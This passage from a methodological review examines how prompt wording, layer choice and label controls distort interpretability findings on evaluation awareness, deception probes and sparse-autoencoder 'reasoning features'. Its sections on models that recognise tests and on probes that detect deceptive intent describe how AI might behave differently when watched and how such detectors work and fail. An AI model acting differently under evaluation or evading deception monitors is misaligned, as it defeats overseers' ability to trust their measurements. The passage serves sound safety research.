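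Correlations over four points can easily be extreme by chance, so this range could be noise. Noël concedes that trends scattered randomly around zero would often produce sign changes like these. To check, Noël split the 400 prompts into random halves and computed each pair's trend on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for the smaller samples. Each wrapper pair's trend is therefore fairly stable across prompts for these four models, though it could change with four other models.

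Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. Both signs appeared again, with correlations from −0.622 to +0.999 in Qwen3 and from −0.843 to +0.995 in OLMo-2. Most wrapper pairs showed a positive trend in all three families, with the highest share, 83%, in OLMo-2. But a researcher who picked one pair at random would get the minority sign between one time in six and two times in five, depending on the family.

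The directions also depend on the wording. Noël measured this in ten models from four families. Two directions built from the same wrapper pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different wrapper pairs had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near 0, so directions from different wrapper pairs do share a component. That component may represent evaluation or vocabulary that the evaluation wrappers have in common.

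The figure of 0.9995 partly reflects the design. The same task text appears under both wrappers, so the subtraction cancels most of its contribution and leaves the difference between the wrappers. The direction from a single task already has a similarity of 0.9925 to the full direction. In the contrastive set that Manek released, the questions themselves vary, and one question gives a similarity of only 0.138. Adding items is useful there, but in Noël's design it mostly makes the estimate of one wording's effect more precise.

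### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory from the 1960s onwards for measurements that depend on how someone chose to make them. Suppose a school wants to rank students by their essays. A student's mark depends on the student's ability, but also on the essay question and the grader. In the theory's terms, students are the objects of measurement, and questions and graders are facets. Researchers estimate how much students, questions and graders each contribute to the variation in marks, then predict how reliable the ranking would be with more questions or graders. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to apply the theory when language models do the grading.

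In Noël's study, the language models are the objects of measurement, and the facets are wrapper pairs and items. What matters for a ranking is whether models respond differently to different wordings, as in this imaginary example:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A study that uses only wording 1 will rank model A above model B however many test prompts it adds, because more prompts only make the estimates of their scores under that wording, 0.25 and 0.15, more precise. The wording affects the two models' scores differently, which is called an interaction. A wording that raised both scores by the same amount would not change the ranking, so that shift doesn't count as an error when the aim is to compare models.

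The reliability of a ranking based on k wrapper pairs and n blocks of items is

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

Here σ²_m is the variance between models after averaging over wordings and items, which is what researchers want to measure. σ²_mw is the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, σ²_mi is the same for items, and σ²_res is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means another set of wordings and items would give the same ranking, and 0 means the ranking contains no information about the models. Averaging over k wordings divides the wording term by k, but increasing n does not change that term.

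Suppose the variances are 1 for models, 9 for model-by-wording, 0.5 for model-by-item and 4 for the residual. With one wording and one block, the reliability is 1/(1 + 9 + 0.5 + 4) = 0.07. Other designs give:

| Wordings (k) | Item blocks (n) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.48 |
| 47 | 10 | 0.80 |

The design with a reliability of 0.10 needs 100 combinations of wording and block, and the design with a reliability of 0.48 needs 90, so the two take a similar amount of work. With only one wording, the reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10, even with infinitely many items.

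In Noël's estimates for the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models account for 0.8% of the variance in the score, and the model-by-wording variance is 13.4 times the model-by-item variance. One wording and one sample of items give a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited wordings instead would raise it to 0.541, which is still below the conventional standard of 0.80.

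Noël recommends about nine wrapper pairs, but that number assumes that the models' true scores differ as much as their published scores. The published scores span 0.102, while the four models' averages over all 36 pairs span only 0.023. In OLMo-2, where the models differ more, ten pairs are needed based on the measured variances. In a stricter analysis of the Qwen2.5 data, which treats evaluation and deployment wrappers as separate facets, 56 evaluation wrappers are needed. The 36 pairs also provide less information than 36 independent pairs would, because they come from only 12 wrappers. Treating them as independent would raise the estimated reliability of the full design from 0.257 to 0.629.

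Low reliability can mean that the instrument is poor or that the models hardly differ. If four students have nearly the same ability, no exam will rank them reliably. The model's share of the variance was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, so the method doesn't always give 0.8%, and estimates from four models are very rough. But in all three families, the model-by-wording variance exceeds the variance between models.

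Part of this interaction may be a real difference between models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked models whether prompts were tests and had them explain their answers. Formatting and artificial-looking details accounted for over 90% of the reasons given by models below 5 billion parameters, but only about 60% near 12 billion. These explanations may not reflect what determines the models' answers. If they do, small and large models rely on different cues, and a change of wording should affect them differently.

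Choices that seem purely technical also affect the result. Noël wrote 12 implementations that all fit the published descriptions of the method but differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include. The choice of implementation accounted for 27.5% of the variance, the largest share of any component. At one point in the project, changing the invisible line-ending characters reversed the sign of a main result.

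### Are all the wordings measuring the same thing?

Averaging over wordings makes sense only if they are interchangeable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies generalizability theory to prompts and requires that all variants measure the same construct, with the task, rubric and answer format held constant. Noël's wrappers keep the task constant, but it is debatable whether they measure the same construct. The evaluation wrappers include a monitored trial, a leaderboard and a certification, and a model might represent being watched by supervisors differently from competing on a leaderboard. The deployment wrappers also differ from each other: one is a supposedly unrecorded private chat, and another places an agent in the middle of a longer job.

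Noël designed these wrappers rather than sampling them from what researchers write, so the size of the wording effect is specific to this set. Near-paraphrases would probably have produced a smaller effect. Noël replies that the set covers existing practice because the correlations reported in both earlier studies fall within the range from the 36 pairs. That shows the range isn't absurdly wide, but it doesn't show how often the wording researchers choose would produce correlations at its extremes.

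Even high reliability would not show what a direction represents. Kishore simulated grades for 120 short texts from three language models, each using four versions of the grading instructions. The average grade had a reliability of 0.93 and agreed closely with simulated human grades, even though Kishore had built in a preference for longer texts. Only a direct check revealed this preference, finding that the models gave 0.23 points more than the humans for each standard deviation of extra length. Similarly, averaging over evaluation wrappers does not remove a cue that they all contain, and the cue makes the score look more reliable.

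### What the text alone can predict

The prompts used for scoring can contain cues that predict the labels. A text-only baseline tests for this by predicting the labels from the text alone. Nguyen and colleagues compared their best all-round direction, which had an AUROC of 0.816, with two such baselines, prompt length (0.584) and the number of special characters (0.598). They concluded that the direction reflected evaluation awareness and not merely spurious cues.

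Noël tried a stronger baseline on the same 400 prompts. This bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a prompt but ignores their order, had an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write", "message" and "me" indicated deployment. The tests in this dataset are artificial multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests. Almost any direction related to format or source should therefore separate them, much as Devbunova found for benchmark layouts.

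The bag-of-words classifier's 0.993 and the direction's 0.816 aren't directly comparable, because the classifier trained on labelled prompts from this dataset, whereas the direction came from a separate contrastive set. But a bag-of-words classifier can score 0.993 on these prompts, so testing on them can't distinguish a direction for evaluation awareness from one for surface form. The refusal data that Arditi and colleagues used has the same weakness, and its bag-of-words AUROC is also 0.993.

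Text-only baselines help researchers judge how much a probe adds. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-frequency classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes' AUROC in Gemma-3-12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a probe that predicts with 0.97 accuracy how a model resolves conflicting instructions. A classifier given only the type of conflict reached 0.80, so the sensible baseline for that probe is 0.80, not 0.50.

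A harder test uses texts whose surface cues suggest the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports such a test for probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. On 220 misleading queries, the probes were 79% accurate, while two strong text-only baselines reached about 62%. A result like this is better evidence that a probe uses information beyond the wording, or at least beyond what those baselines can extract from it.

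### Shuffled labels

A text-only baseline shows what the scoring prompts reveal. A control task measures how well the same procedure would score if its labels were meaningless. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising the label for each word. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

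| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can learn arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that random labels still depend on which word is present, and activations contain that information, so control accuracy doesn't measure only the probe's own learning. In its experiments, a method that other tests had rated the most selective reached 74% on the control task and ranked as the least selective.

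The control must also preserve any structure the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning helps the model answer directly. Transplants work more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, so position can't help explain the gap between the real and control probes. The real probes still scored higher, by 0.28 AUROC on average in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

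A difference-in-means direction isn't trained on the prompts that score it, so Noël adapted the idea. In Manek's contrastive set, each question i appears with two different answer letters, giving activations a_i and b_i. The real direction is the average of a_i − b_i. Noël multiplied each difference by a random sign s_i, either +1 or −1:

d = (1/N) Σ s_i(a_i − b_i)

Assigning random signs to the N questions removes the direction's consistent meaning but leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. Noël ran this control on four Qwen2.5 models, using both prompt formats found in Manek's released code. The shuffled directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For the 7B model, the published score was 0.190, and the shuffled directions averaged 0.220 under one format and 0.203 under the other. One model exceeded its shuffled scores by two standard deviations under the first format and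 two others did so under the second, but none did so under both.

### Why a meaningless direction scores above zero

A meaningless direction has an average AUROC of 0.5 but typically scores above zero, because the score is the largest absolute distance from 0.5 over all layers. If a direction has AUROCs of 0.47, 0.52 and 0.44 at three layers, the distances are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.06, and the score is 0.06. With 200 prompts in each group, the AUROC of pure noise has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the score over ten independent layers would typically be about 0.05.

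That is well below the shuffled scores of around 0.2, so chance in the sample of prompts can't be the whole explanation. The two groups of prompts also really do differ, and in many dimensions at once. Suppose activations have 100 independent entries with a standard deviation of 1, and the group means differ by 0.3 in each entry. A random direction will pick up some of these differences. Noël gives an approximation for the typical separation d′, measured in standard deviations:

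d′² ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ)

Here |δ|² is the squared distance between the group means, and tr(Σ) is the total variance within a group, summed over entries. In the example, |δ|² = 100 × 0.09 = 9 and tr(Σ) = 100, so d′ is 0.3. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58 or 0.42, depending on which way the direction points. Both give a score of about 0.08 at a single layer, and taking the maximum over layers raises the score.

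This helps explain why random directions stayed near an AUROC of 0.5 at every layer in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026). The evaluation directions exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in each of six models. Heidari et al. averaged the random directions' AUROCs without taking the distance from 0.5, so values of 0.42 and 0.58 would cancel, and they selected the best layer only for the evaluation directions. Cancellation may not fully explain the result, since the random AUROCs also varied little, and the test prompts were different. The result is reasonable evidence that the evaluation direction isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the direction tracks evaluation, because the test compared prompts from an honesty benchmark with real user chats.

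### What remains of the published trends

The correlation between score and model size that Chaudhary and colleagues reported remains after the one correction Noël could apply. Noël estimated how much of each model's score would arise just from choosing the best layer, and subtracted it. The typical correction was 30% of the score, but it was similar for small and large models, so the correlation fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. The shuffled-label control would have required running all 15 models, some with up to 70 billion parameters. The correction also doesn't address wording, and Chaudhary and colleagues found that changing the template that formats a conversation substantially changed GPT-OSS-20B's score.

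They also left the Qwen family out of their main analysis because its scores didn't fit the pattern, and they suspected that the models had been trained on benchmark data. Noël found that the smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones under 18 of the 36 wrapper pairs. Exposure to the benchmark should raise a model's score whatever the wrapper, so wording is a plausible alternative explanation. Excluding a family because it breaks a trend also makes the trend look more general than it is.

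Manek also found that the layer with the highest AUROC moves from late in small models to early in large ones. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case 83%, while the peak AUROC changed much less. Several layers score almost equally well, so small changes in the data determine which one scores highest. Some of the shifts Manek reported are larger than 26%, so the best layer's depth may really change with model size, but the position of a single best layer is weak evidence for this.

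Noël attributes the disagreement between the two studies to wording, but the evidence is indirect. Noël's experiment shows that wording can produce either sign, but both studies appear to have used the same 203 question pairs from Nguyen and colleagues. They tested different generations of models and may have processed the prompts differently, and either difference could explain the conflict. In the released data, two score files also store layers and items in the opposite order from the rest, and the sign of one published trend depends on which order is correct.

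### Wording in deception probes

The choice of prompt also dominates the results in research on deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model an honest or a deceptive system prompt, inserted the same factual statement as its reply in both cases, and trained each probe to predict which prompt the model had been given. The probes differed in the pair of system prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens used. The team measured how well each probe detected deception in other datasets.

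The pair of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the system prompts explained 71.0%. These percentages describe differences between probes for one model, so they aren't comparable with Noël's 0.8%, which describes differences between models. But in both experiments the wording of the condition mattered far more than the content it contained.

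Natarajan and colleagues argue that the probes detect an intention to deceive and that different prompts elicit different kinds of intention, such as concealing information or bluffing, so they don't regard the effect of wording as an artefact. They wrote a pair of prompts for each of 16 kinds of deception and tested the resulting probes on artificial examples of each kind. The matching probe ranked among the top three for eight of the 16 kinds and beat a general honest-versus-deceptive probe for 12. Matching also seemed to help on a dataset of lies told under pressure, where a probe for dishonesty under pressure had an AUROC of 0.697, compared with 0.374 for the general probe.

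The 70.6% figure doesn't favour this interpretation over a simple effect of wording. The pool of prompts deliberately mixed many kinds of deception with controls such as jokes and role-play, and prompts will explain more of the variance when the pool is more varied. Each kind of deception also had only one pair of prompts, so the effect of kind can't be separated from the effect of wording. Several paraphrases for each kind would make that possible. If the probes track different intentions, those built from paraphrases of "conceal how you know things" should perform alike, and differently from those built from paraphrases of "state your answer confidently even if you're unsure".

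## Do "reasoning features" respond to reasoning or to the words that go with it?

Some behaviours come with characteristic wording that experimenters don't choose, unlike the wording of a wrapper. When a language model works through a problem before answering, it writes a reasoning trace, and these traces are full of words such as "wait" and "maybe". A latent that is more active on traces than on other text may represent either reasoning or this vocabulary.

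### Latents chosen by vocabulary

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used words associated with reasoning to search for reasoning latents in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They picked ten words that were much more common in R1's traces than in formal solutions to the same problems. Khamadeev and Galichin (2025), in *Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models*, give "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" as typical examples. The hypothesis is that such words mark the moments when the model reasons.

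Galichin and colleagues then scored each of the 65,536 latents in an SAE:

score_i = p_i · H_i^0.7 − q_i

Here p_i is latent i's share of all latents' mean activation near the ten words, from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it. q_i is its share everywhere else. H_i measures how evenly the latent responds to the ten words, from 0 (only one of them) to 1 (all ten equally). A latent that detects only "wait" therefore scores badly, but one that detects hesitant wording in general can still score well, because the score depends only on where the words are.

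They read examples for the 200 highest-scoring latents and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model with each of the 46 on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. They kept the nine latents that improved accuracy most, along with latent 3942, which shortened the traces. Their main results are a gain of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and traces 20.5% longer. The table gives some of their results on MATH-500 and on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

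| Latent amplified | MATH-500 accuracy | Trace length (thousand tokens) | AIME accuracy | Trace length (thousand tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 3.9 | 53.3% | 12.4 |
| 4395 | 95.4% | 4.1 | 56.7% | 14.7 |
| 16778 | 94.0% | 4.7 | 56.7% | 14.1 |
| 61104 | 95.0% | 3.6 | 66.7% | 12.0 |
| 3942 | 93.0% | 3.4 | 56.7% | 11.1 |

The two headline figures came from different latents, the 2.2-point gain (11 problems out of 500) from latent 4395 and the longest traces from latent 16778. The largest gain on AIME, four problems out of 30, came from latent 61104, which slightly shortened the traces. So the results don't show that these latents help by making the model reason for longer.

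The MATH-500 gains also partly reflect selection, since the same benchmark was used to screen the latents and to test them. The gains on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, are better evidence. All six screened latents in the published table produced gains on both, although the table omits the other three.

Galichin and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen latents, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on these latents in particular. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) includes such a control, comparing steering with a latent for conversational surprise to steering with random latents, both conversational and non-conversational.

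A comparison of models provides further support. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the base Llama model and ordinary text, then continued training it with the reasoning model, reasoning traces, or both. At each stage they counted how many of the 46 latents had a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

| Model | Text | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary | 0% |
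| Reasoning | Ordinary | 0% |
| Base | Traces | 4% |
| Reasoning | Traces | 60% or 51%, depending on the order of training |

If the 46 latents only detected words, many of them should have appeared when the base model read traces, which contain the same words. Only 4% did, which is probably the paper's best evidence that they do more than that. However, the 46 came from an SAE trained on the reasoning model, with traces as half of its text. The last row comes closest to repeating those conditions, so perhaps any latent from that SAE would be most likely to reappear there. Matching a random set of its latents in the same way would test this.

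### Why sparsity favours a stable word

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why an SAE might keep the word and lose the reasoning. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ represents a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, such as how it is phrased and divided into steps. It is random with mean zero and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions, all perpendicular to v₁ and to one another. Its expected squared length is 1, so the varied part of the activation has an expected energy (squared length) of b².

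The sparse code z for this activation minimises

|h − Wz|² + λ Σ|z_i|

where the columns of W are the k directions and λ sets the penalty for using them. Because the directions are perpendicular, each entry of the code can be worked out separately. The best code moves every entry of the activation towards zero by λ/2, and any entry smaller than λ/2 becomes exactly zero. The cue is a single entry of size a, so it survives as a − λ/2. The varied part consists of k − 1 entries with a typical size of b/√(k−1). As k grows, these entries shrink, and more of them fall below the threshold.

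Ma and colleagues prove that the expected energy left in the varied part is at most b²Ψ(u), where

Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2)/u and u = λ√(k−1)/(2b)

The quantity u is the threshold λ/2 divided by the typical size of an entry. Suppose λ/b = 0.2, so the threshold is 0.1b. A typical entry is 0.1b with 100 varied dimensions, so u = 1, and 0.033b with 900, so u = 3. The table shows how much energy survives, using both the bound and an exact formula from the proof. The last column is for a cue with the same energy as the varied part (a = b).

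| Varied dimensions | u | Varied part, at most | Varied part, exact | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 48% | 15% | 81% |
| 900 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% | 81% |

Some SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the K largest entries. Ma and colleagues prove a similar bound for these. With K = 10 and 900 varied dimensions, at most 19% of the varied part's energy remains.

The theorem assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If some direction were active whenever the model reasoned, regardless of wording, a sparse code would keep it as easily as it keeps the cue. The theorem therefore applies only if reasoning is diffuse, which has to be tested experimentally.

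In this model, a method can also miss the reasoning component without sparsity. Since g averages to zero, the mean activation on reasoning texts is a·v₁. If ordinary texts contain neither component, the difference-in-means direction captures only the cue. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, and note that it doesn't cover how an SAE learns its directions.

### Inserting the trigger words

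The experiments cover 22 configurations, which combine six open models, several layers and two collections of reasoning traces, one for hard maths problems and one for general questions. For comparison, Ma and colleagues used ordinary text from the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, books, academic writing and other sources. They cut every text to 64 tokens. In 20 configurations they selected latents by Cohen's d, as described earlier, and in the other two they used AUROC or how much more often a latent was active on traces.

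They first tested whether a few words are enough to activate a latent. For each of the top 100 latents, they found the tokens on which it was most active in the traces and inserted some of these into ordinary texts, for example by placing three at the start. They tried eight ways of doing this, compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones, and classified the latent by the largest Cohen's d. An effect of 0.8 or more counted as large, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium and 0.2 to 0.5 as small.

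| Model and traces | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27, maths | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22, maths | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| R1-trained Llama-8B, layer 19, maths | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| R1-trained Llama-8B, layer 19, general | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13, general | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

Between 45% and 90% of latents responded at least slightly in the 14 main configurations, and between 43% and 96% did across all 22. Chance doesn't explain this. With 500 texts in each group, the standard error of Cohen's d is about 0.06, so even the best of eight attempts would rarely reach 0.2 by luck. Counting only large effects, the range is 23% to 66% in the main configurations and 1% to 8% in the two Gemma 2 models.

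A response to inserted words also doesn't show that a latent responds only to words. In the formula f = αB + βC, the test shows that β is above zero but doesn't measure α. Ma and colleagues compared activation levels in one configuration, Gemma-3-12B at layer 22. Inserting the words closed nearly the whole gap in mean activation between ordinary texts and traces (417 on ordinary texts, 550 after the insertion and 558 on traces), but only about a third of the gap in median activation (26, 69 and 144).

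The two Llama rows use the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained, but Ma and colleagues selected their own latents from it and did not test the 46 that Galichin and colleagues had identified. The results therefore cast doubt on those 46 latents but do not rule out that they respond to reasoning.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

A second test covered up to 20 latents from each configuration that had barely responded to inserted words. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received each latent's top tokens and some traces that strongly activated it, then proposed a pattern the latent might detect. In each round, Gemini wrote five texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases that kept the traces' reasoning but changed the wording.

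A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the latent's activation exceeded half its maximum on the traces. A paraphrase counted as one if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three counterexamples of each kind or ten rounds. Gemini then classified the latent.

For example, latent 4010 in Gemma-3-4B was highly active on traces that solve simple sums and begin with "First, I need to".

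| Text | Reasoning? | The phrase? | Latent 4010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace that works out how many marbles Olivia has | Yes | Yes | Highly active |
| "First, I need to wipe the table." | No | Yes | Highly active |
| "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally." | Yes | No | Nearly inactive |

The last two rows cover the combinations missing from the original comparison. In both, the latent's activation tracks the phrase, so it is hard to defend this latent as a reasoning feature.

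Gemini classified none of the 248 latents in the main configurations as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also found none among the 126 additional latents from the other configurations. The latents commonly responded to planning phrases such as "Let's break down" and formal openings such as "We are given".

Other researchers have found similar cues. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) reports that many latents that predict a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions are entangled with the format, the topic or the structure of the answer options. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for latents that were active across languages as models reasoned. Translation changes the vocabulary but keeps the digits, punctuation and order of steps. The most consistently shared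 latents marked either the start of a step or the transition to the answer, often on a colon or a full stop. The search used activations from just before the answer, so it was especially likely to find latents for answer boundaries.

Some of the counterexamples in the appendix are less clear than the one about the table. For latent 14872, one of the texts supposedly without reasoning describes someone who is assembling a bookshelf and works out which board goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes. Many people would call that reasoning. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later study of reasoning latents, treats planning as a kind of reasoning and defines it as organising actions toward a goal. By that definition, several of the counterexamples are examples of reasoning.

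Some paraphrases have the opposite problem. Latent 491 was highly active on a trace in which the model deliberates about which ethical concerns to discuss. One paraphrase says only that the risks are greatest when developers collect data. It keeps the topic and a conclusion but contains no deliberation, so a true detector of reasoning should be inactive on it.

### Would a genuine feature pass?

Neither the paper nor its appendices include a positive control, which here would be a feature that researchers already accept as genuine. Without one, a result of 0 out of 248 could mean that the latents are poor or that the tests reject everything. The control wouldn't have to involve reasoning. Ma and colleagues could have checked whether Gemini accepted a latent for a well-understood topic under equivalent criteria. They could also have built an artificial feature that follows human labels of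 reasoning, with some noise, and run it through the same search.

Even a good detector can fail such a search. Suppose a latent responds wrongly to 10% of the texts of each kind and the attempts are independent. Over ten rounds, Gemini would write up to 50 texts of each kind and would find three counterexamples of each kind about 79% of the time.

The speed of the search is therefore more informative than the zero. Ma and colleagues give figures for 153 latents, and for 75% of them the search finished within two rounds, after at most ten texts of each kind. A latent with an error rate of 10% would fail that quickly only about 0.5% of the time. If Gemini's texts were what they were supposed to be, most of these latents must have had much higher error rates. Gemini wrote the texts and gave the verdicts, and Ma and colleagues report no human check of either.

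The candidates were also weak detectors before anyone tried to refute them. In Gemma-3-4B at layer 22, the 100 latents with the best AUROC on maths traces averaged 0.667, so a typical one was more active on a random trace than on a random ordinary text only two times in three. These latents fall far short of Ma and colleagues' definition, which requires a feature to be reliably active on reasoning. Their weakness also makes the paraphrase test easier to fail, because if a latent is already inactive on many traces, it is unsurprising to find a paraphrase on which it is inactive. Ma and colleagues could have measured how often each latent fell below the 5% threshold on unaltered traces.

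Probably no single latent could satisfy the definition. Reasoning includes deduction, counterfactuals, planning and correcting mistakes, and an SAE tends to split such broad categories into narrower latents. A perfect detector of backtracking (abandoning one approach and trying another) would be inactive on a straightforward deduction, so it would satisfy the definition only if "reasoning" meant any one of these processes rather than all of them. The definition is useful for testing whether a latent represents reasoning in general, but researchers need narrower definitions and matching texts to test narrower claims.

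### The comparison text

The candidates also depend on the comparison text, which Ma and colleagues took from the Pile. A language model wrote the reasoning traces, often in the first person and in answer to a question, whereas people wrote most of the Pile for other purposes. Any latent for first-person planning or a chatbot's style will therefore have a high Cohen's d. The Pile also includes academic writing, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some Pile passages may contain implicit reasoning, which would lower Cohen's d for a real reasoning latent.

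The choice of traces also affects which latents are found. In six Gemma 3 configurations, the maths and general traces shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 latents. Latents that respond to reasoning in general should have appeared in both lists. The small overlap is consistent with most candidates reflecting topic and style, although different problems may also require different kinds of reasoning.

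The 64-token limit probably matters too, because a text that short is more likely to contain a plan than a correction that comes hundreds of tokens later. This may be why so many candidates responded to phrases like "First, I need to", while the search by Galichin and colleagues, which used longer stretches of the traces, centred on words like "wait".

A closer comparison would pair a reasoning trace with a formal solution to the same problem. Galichin and colleagues had such pairs but used them only to choose their ten words. These pairs would still differ in tone and length, so a better set would add formal solutions that explore and reject an approach without the usual vocabulary, and chatty texts that use "wait" and "maybe" often but don't solve any problem.

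### Steering that lowered accuracy

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its top three latents, at the same relative strength that Galichin and colleagues used. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with the first latent, 20.2% with the second and 33.3% with the third. On AIME, the number of correct answers out of 30 fell from eight to six with the first latent and to three with the second, and stayed at eight with the third.

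Ma and colleagues call these "minimal changes" in their abstract and describe little effect on benchmark performance in their lay summary for the conference. Both descriptions fit only the third latent. A fall of 24 points is large, and 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The model probably often failed to produce a usable answer, perhaps because the steering was too strong. Ma and colleagues tested only one strength on their model, whereas Galichin and colleagues tried several before choosing one for theirs. Ma and colleagues also included no random latents for comparison.

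Galichin and colleagues used a different model and different latents, so these results don't contradict the gains they found. The results also don't establish what the latents represent, since steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction can disrupt its output.

### No single latent, or no representation?

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual latents that researchers select by contrast. They don't rule out that some latents mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning, that reasoning is spread across many latents, or that the model represents it in a way no linear method can read.

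Their mathematical model assumes that the activation contains the reasoning, as b·g, and that the sparse code discards it. A linear probe would also have trouble finding it, since g averages to zero. But the squared length of b·g is zero on texts without reasoning, while on reasoning texts, with 100 varied dimensions, it has a mean of b² and a standard deviation of 0.14b². In this model, a simple nonlinear detector based on the squared length would separate the two groups almost perfectly, even though no single latent did.

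Wang, Yang and colleagues provide experimental evidence for a similar point. They trained several SAEs on the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B. Two were ordinary SAEs, which encode one token at a time. Another, called Mean-Chunk, encodes the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens, so its latents can represent properties shared across the passage.

For each of five kinds of reasoning, the researchers chose one latent from each SAE using passages that another model had written. They set each latent's detection threshold to flag at most 5% of ordinary documents. They then had every held-out passage rewritten twice, once with the reasoning but without the cue words, and once with the cue words but without the reasoning. Of the backtracking passages rewritten without cue words, the Mean-Chunk latent detected 66%, while the latents from the two token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

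All the SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same model, so the activations contained information about backtracking even though the chosen token-level latents did not capture it. This experiment also comes closest to the positive control that Ma and colleagues lacked, because it shows that a latent can do fairly well without the familiar words.

The comparison favours Mean-Chunk in one respect, because the passages without reasoning keep the words that most strongly activated the two token-level SAEs, but not necessarily words that would activate Mean-Chunk. Its success at ignoring these passages is therefore weaker evidence than its detection of backtracking without cues. It still detected only 66% of the cases, and language models wrote and checked all the passages in the test.

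In both studies, the models read text that other models had written. A latent that detects a passage about a change of plan may not be active when the model changes its own plan. To test this, researchers would need to record activations while a model solves problems itself, and label the points where it abandons an approach without announcing it. The experiment described earlier that transplanted activations from a model's own reasoning is a partial test.

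## What happens when labels come from a classifier or from the instruction in the prompt?

To study a model's behaviour, researchers must decide which of its replies show that behaviour. Labelling thousands of replies by hand is slow, so the labels usually come from a classifier, an LLM judge, or the instruction that produced the text. Errors in the labels carry over into the feature scores. In the ranking by Joad and colleagues, for example, every latent's score depended on which replies counted as refusals. The damage from label errors depends less on their number than on whether they correlate with something the candidate feature responds to.

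### Random errors make a difference smaller

Two numbers describe how reliable a label is. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of texts labelled as showing the behaviour that really show it. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of texts labelled as lacking the behaviour that really lack it.

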